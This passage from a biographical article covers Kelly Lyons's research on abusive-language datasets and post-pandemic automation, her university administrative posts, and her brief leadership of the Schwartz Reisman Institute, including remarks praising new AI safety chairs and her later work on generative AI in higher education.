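*Enhancing Machine Learning in Abusive Language Detection with Dataset Aggregation*, which Researchr lists among Lyons's contributions to CASCON 2025, also concerns combining data from different sources. A program that detects abuse learns from messages that people have already labelled. Several datasets together offer more examples, and more varied ones, than any single dataset, but their creators used different labels. One may have marked messages as "toxic", another as "hateful" and a third as "offensive", each using different criteria. If researchers pool the data without reconciling the labels, the program may learn from two nearly identical messages, one labelled abusive and the other not.

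Lyons and another group of researchers, or one that overlaps with it, addressed the labels directly.

In *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025) compared the classification systems of 18 existing datasets and combined them into a single scheme with five categories and 17 dimensions. The categories are a message's context, target, intensity, directness and theme. A blunt insult to one person and a veiled remark about an ethnic group would differ in target, directness and theme, whereas a simpler scheme might label both "offensive". Researchers could use the scheme to see which labels from different datasets mean the same thing before merging the data. Because the scheme comes from existing datasets, it may miss kinds of abuse that none of their creators labelled.

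### Automation and jobs after the pandemic

CanCOVID's *Canada's workforce in the Digital Age* records that Lyons received a $29,587 Knowledge Synthesis Grant from SSHRC in 2020. Her team was one of 36 in a competition that SSHRC ran with the Future Skills Centre to summarize what researchers already knew about skills and work in a digital economy. She and Michelle Alexopoulos, an economist at the University of Toronto, studied how the pandemic had affected the spread of AI, data science and robotics in Canada, and what this meant for workers.

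In *Evaluating the Future of Skills, Jobs, and Policies for the Post COVID Digital Economy*, Alexopoulos and Lyons (2021) reviewed the literature in two ways. They used software to extract topics from large numbers of newspaper articles and consultants' reports, and they read studies closely for a systematic review. Because official statistics arrive too slowly to track a sudden change, they also looked at job postings, robot installations, job titles on LinkedIn and downloads of machine-learning software.

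They found that the pandemic had delayed many Canadian firms' plans to invest in these technologies and had slowed innovation overall. The job disruption that forecasters had predicted might therefore come a few years late, with exceptions such as retail. Recent studies estimated that 10% to 22% of Canadian jobs were at risk of replacement or transformation, compared with 9% to 42% in earlier studies. The risk seemed greater for workers aged 18 to 24 or over 55, those with less education and those in routine occupations. Recent Canadian studies had found no significant difference by gender or disability.

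These estimates combine jobs that would disappear with jobs that would only change. Alexopoulos and Lyons noted that most of the Canadian figures came from consulting firms and think tanks, and that most of the research predated the pandemic and concerned other countries. Their own work predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so it reflects what analysts expected from earlier forms of automation and is a poor guide to the effects of current AI.

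SSHRC's summary suggests basic income supports, help for businesses to invest and retrain staff, and short courses and internships in skills employers need. It also calls for better real-time data so that governments can judge when workers need help. Alexopoulos and Lyons produced two conference papers from the project, one of which used patent filings to measure the pandemic's effect on AI innovation. They presented the work at a Bank of Canada event in May 2021 and scheduled a seminar at the Schwartz Reisman Institute for that October.

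## University administration and the Schwartz Reisman Institute

Lyons did her research on automation and jobs while helping the Faculty of Information through the pandemic. She had been its Associate Dean, Academic, from 2015 to 2020, a post that at most universities covers a faculty's degree programs, courses and teaching. She then served until 2021 as the Dean's Advisor on Pandemic Planning and Response. Her University of Toronto profile lists the titles and dates of these posts but does not describe what she changed in them.

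From January to June 2023, Lyons was Acting Vice-Dean, Research and Program Innovation, in the University of Toronto's School of Graduate Studies. When Vina Goghari, a clinical psychologist, took up the same job, she described it in the school's article *SGS's new Vice-Dean, Research and Program Innovation on inclusive excellence*. Much of the job concerns how the university designs its graduate programs. Goghari wanted them to admit a wider range of students and to drop requirements that add work without making a degree more rigorous. The job also included a support network for the professors who run graduate programs, a fund offering ten grants of $5,000 a year for new teaching practices, and efforts to make laboratories better places to work. These were Goghari's plans, so they indicate the scope of the job but not what Lyons did in her six months.

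### Service to the profession

Lyons joined the Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computer scientists, the year she moved to Toronto. She was a member-at-large until 2012 and also sat on the society's Women's Executive Council. From 2020 to 2022 she was on the board of the Service Science Section of INFORMS, an international association for operations research and analytics.

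She was on the board of CS-Can/Info-Can from 2020 to 2023 and received its Distinguished Service Award in 2023. She also chaired the 2023–24 selection committee for its Lifetime Achievement award, according to CS-Can/Info-Can's *Awards Committees*. That award recognizes a whole career in research, teaching, service or a combination.

Lyons also received a 2018 Distinguished Reviewer Award from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. In 2021 she served on the program committee of ESEC/FSE, another conference in the field, and Researchr lists her as chair of two sessions there on machine learning for software engineering. Her university profile also lists a 2015 best paper award from CASCON and three software patents. It does not name the patents, but one may be the IBM patent on software dependencies.

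Lyons's work for women in computing began at about the same time as her academic career. She sat on the steering committee of the Ontario Celebration of Women in Computing, first held in 2010, and co-chaired the second conference with Renée Miller, her collaborator on knowledge bases. The Ontario conference later merged with its counterparts in the Pacific Northwest and Atlantic Canada to form the national conference CAN-CWiC. Lyons told KMDI that attendance and sponsorship had grown a great deal since 2010. She also said that the number of women in computer science had fallen over the previous thirty years, while the number in biology had risen. The conferences were meant to reverse that decline, but their growth does not show whether they succeeded.

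### The Schwartz Reisman Institute and its posts

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI) is a network whose members mostly keep their jobs in other departments. SRI's *Our Community* puts the network's size at more than 180 researchers from 20 disciplines, including computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists. Most of the researchers are at the University of Toronto.

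The institute's titles sound alike but involve quite different amounts of responsibility.

| Post | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Leads the institute | Gillian Hadfield, 2019 to 2023 |
| Schwartz Reisman Chair | Leads research in a five-year position that need not go with the directorship | Roger Grosse, from July 2024 |
| Associate director | Helps lead the institute and acts as a research lead | Lyons, 2023 |
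| Research lead | Helps set the direction of research | Beth Coleman, from 2023 |
| Faculty fellow | Carries out a particular project, usually over two years | Kristina McElheran, 2024 to 2026 |
| Faculty affiliate | Belongs to the network without a leadership role | Lyons, in November 2026 |

The Schwartz Reisman Institute asked its first research leads to work with the director on an agenda that joined computer science to the social sciences and humanities. Fellows have narrower tasks. McElheran, for example, proposed to study whether suggestions from language models could make hiring and job design more inclusive. By 2024, the institute had given fellowships to more than 100 people and awarded more than $1 million (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2024). On those rounded figures, the average is about $10,000 each, which is enough to help with a project but not to fund a research group.

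Affiliates have a looser connection. They include Michelle Alexopoulos, who wrote the review of automation and jobs with Lyons, and Hadfield, who has since moved to Johns Hopkins University.

### From affiliate to interim director

Lyons was already an affiliate of the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) when she joined its leadership. In 2022 and 2023 she hosted Women in AI, a speaker and mentorship series of six events that SRI organized with the consulting firm Deloitte. SRI planned the series to introduce women working on AI to an international audience. More than 1,000 people took part.

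The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI leadership team welcomes Beth Coleman, Kelly Lyons, and Anna Su* (2023) named Lyons as one of three associate directors. Lisa Austin, a law professor, was leaving the same position for a residency at Harvard and was due to return to it for the 2024–25 academic year. Lyons may have been filling in for her.

The sources differ on when Lyons started in the position. Her university profile gives July 2023, the month after her term as acting vice-dean ended. The University of Toronto Faculty of Information gives September, and its announcement, *Professors Lyons and Coleman join Schwartz Reisman Institute's leadership team* (2023), is dated September 5. She may have started in July, before the announcement at the beginning of the teaching year. Either way, she held the position for six months at most.

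The 2023 announcement describes Lyons as an expert in human-computer interaction, particularly accessibility, whose work had been instrumental in shaping that field. Her research on graph drawing and social tools overlaps with human-computer interaction, but accessibility was not the main subject of any of her larger projects. Her profile instead lists service science, knowledge mobilization, data science and software engineering, which describe her publications much better.

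Hadfield, a law professor who works on AI governance, had directed the institute since it began. On November 10, 2023, Melanie Woodin, the dean of Arts and Science, announced that Lyons would take over as interim director on January 1, according to memos in the University of Toronto's *Vice-Deans + Associate Deans*. Hadfield continued to do research at the institute and remained the Schwartz Reisman Chair until June. She had recently won a senior fellowship for AI research from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization. The institute said Lyons's experience in knowledge mobilization could help it get more from research across its many disciplines.

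### Six months as interim director

Lyons's best-documented link to the institute's work in this period is its annual conference, Absolutely Interdisciplinary, which pairs scholars from different disciplines to discuss a common question. In the institute's *SRI's annual conference, Absolutely Interdisciplinary, returns in May of 2024* (2024), Lyons invited researchers from fields as far apart as economics and medicine. The 2024 conference ran from May 6 to 8 and was the first in the series to use the university's new Schwartz Reisman Innovation Campus.

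Lyons moderated a two-hour session on the last day about two efforts to collect facts about AI, according to the program in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2024* (2024). Ray Perrault represented the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly compilation of data. Peter Loewen, a political scientist and another of SRI's associate directors, represented a survey of public opinion. They were to explain the aims and methods of their reports and what researchers and policymakers could learn from them.

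The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI* reports that Loewen led the survey, which covered 21 countries. The institute's *SRI/PEARL joint project explores global public opinion on AI* (2024) adds that Stanford had included some of the survey's data in the AI Index, released on April 15, so the survey report and the AI Index were not independent on public opinion. The survey was prominent SRI research during Lyons's term, but Loewen's team did the work and Lyons's part was to chair the discussion.

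The conference closed with a lecture on AI and democracy by Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University. SRI and the Faculty of Information organized the lecture together, reviving a series that the faculty had begun in 1989. Lyons belonged to both and may have helped bring them together, though neither credits her with the idea.

In June the institute announced her successor, David Lie, a computer security researcher who had been one of its first research leads. He began a four-year term as director on July 1. Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, Toronto computer scientists who specialize in AI safety, began five-year terms as Schwartz Reisman Chairs the same day. Until then the institute had only one chair, held by Hadfield. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024) credits Sheila McIlraith, an associate director, with a leading role in turning the institute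 towards AI safety, but does not credit Lyons with that change or with choosing the new chairs.

Between January 2023 and June 2024, Lyons held three leadership posts, none for more than six months. Such short terms leave little time to start and finish a program, which may be why so few of SRI's activities are credited to her.

### Her public statements on AI

Lyons's quoted remarks about AI are brief, and most come from announcements by her employer. When she became interim director, she said she was eager to find new ways to "advance research on the social impacts of powerful new technologies". She described the time as a critical moment but did not explain why.

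In the same announcement, the institute referred to a worldwide push for AI policy, calls to regulate the most advanced models and concern about existential risk, meaning the possibility that AI could lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. These remarks are the institute's own and appear in a passage about Hadfield's fellowship. Lyons's quotation does not mention regulation or existential risk.

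Her most direct comment on AI safety came at the end of her term, when she said that Grosse and Duvenaud were "doing incredibly important work in AI safety, governance, and alignment". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. She added that their appointments would help Canada lead in ensuring that powerful technologies "are deployed responsibly, safely, and for public benefit".

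The work she praised deals with severe risks. Both researchers were then working at the university and with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Duvenaud was designing tests and safeguards for future models that might be catastrophically misaligned. Grosse had spoken at the May conference about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system does not pose a catastrophic risk. One of the tools he discussed traces a model's output to the training examples most responsible for it. Developers could use it to check how each stage of training had changed the model's behaviour.

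Her praise is some evidence that she took this research seriously, since she could have congratulated the two men on their reputations without mentioning their subject. But people expect an outgoing director to speak well of new appointments, and such announcements rarely include doubts. The phrase about responsible deployment is also close to the institute's founding aims, which included developing and deploying AI in "responsible and inclusive" ways. Someone concerned mainly about jobs, privacy or biased software could have said the same thing. Lyons does not indicate in the statement how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, or whether she would support stricter regulation.

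The surrounding article again goes beyond what Lyons herself says. It describes a growing debate about the risks of advanced AI and mentions Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning and a member of SRI's advisory board. Hinton had filled the university's Convocation Hall in November 2023 for a lecture on whether digital intelligence would replace biological intelligence. In the same article, Monique Crichlow, the institute's executive director, linked the appointments to Canada's plan for an AI safety institute.

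Lyons has long spoken about who takes part in technology. In 2024 she was one of nine women who contributed to a *Forbes* article by Hessie Jones on the struggle of women in AI for recognition. According to the University of Toronto's summary, she drew attention to the Women in AI series. This fits with her years of work on the women's conferences and suggests a lasting concern. Some years earlier, speaking about digital systems in general, she told KMDI that its researchers had "an obligation to consider the far reaching and pervasiveness of technology".

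### Generative AI in universities

After leaving the directorship, Lyons turned to what universities should do about generative AI, a question closer to her administrative experience. On November 13, 2025, she and three others opened a full-day workshop on the subject at CASCON. In the half hour they shared, Hausi Müller explained the reasons for holding the workshop, Elisa Baniassad introduced the issues for teaching, Jörg-Rüdiger Sack introduced those for research, and Lyons introduced the challenges and opportunities for administration.

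CASCON's *Navigating Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) says that AI might provide personal tutoring and take over routine tasks, but that it also raises concerns about cheating, sustainability and what it means to learn. The organizers thought that universities had responded with fragmented policies and that the debate had become polarized. They wanted participants to compare what had worked and leave with practical steps. After two invited talks, participants were to split into groups on teaching, research, and administration and policy, and each group would then report back.

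The published agenda gives the subject of Lyons's introduction but not its content. It also leaves out the administration group's conclusions, so it is unclear what advice, if any, the event produced. Researchr lists her as an author of a 2025 CASCON workshop with a different title, *Generative AI in Academic Research, Teaching, and Administration*. This is probably the same event, since the three subjects match. If so, she helped plan it as well as speaking at it.

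Ivey Chiu, who manages AI research partnerships at Telus, gave the workshop's invited talk on generative AI in the workplace. Lyons's fullest public work on AI and jobs is still her 2021 review with Alexopoulos.

The following year, Lyons was an author of another workshop, *Human + AI: Augmenting the Capabilities of Researchers, Teachers, and Learners*, part of the CASCON meeting at York University in Toronto, which CASCON (2026) scheduled for November 9 to 12. The title suggests an interest in AI that helps people do their work better instead of replacing them. The 2025 organizers had made a similar distinction when they invited students to discuss how AI could add to their learning without replacing it. Lyons shared responsibility for both workshops with colleagues, and neither title is a statement of her own position.
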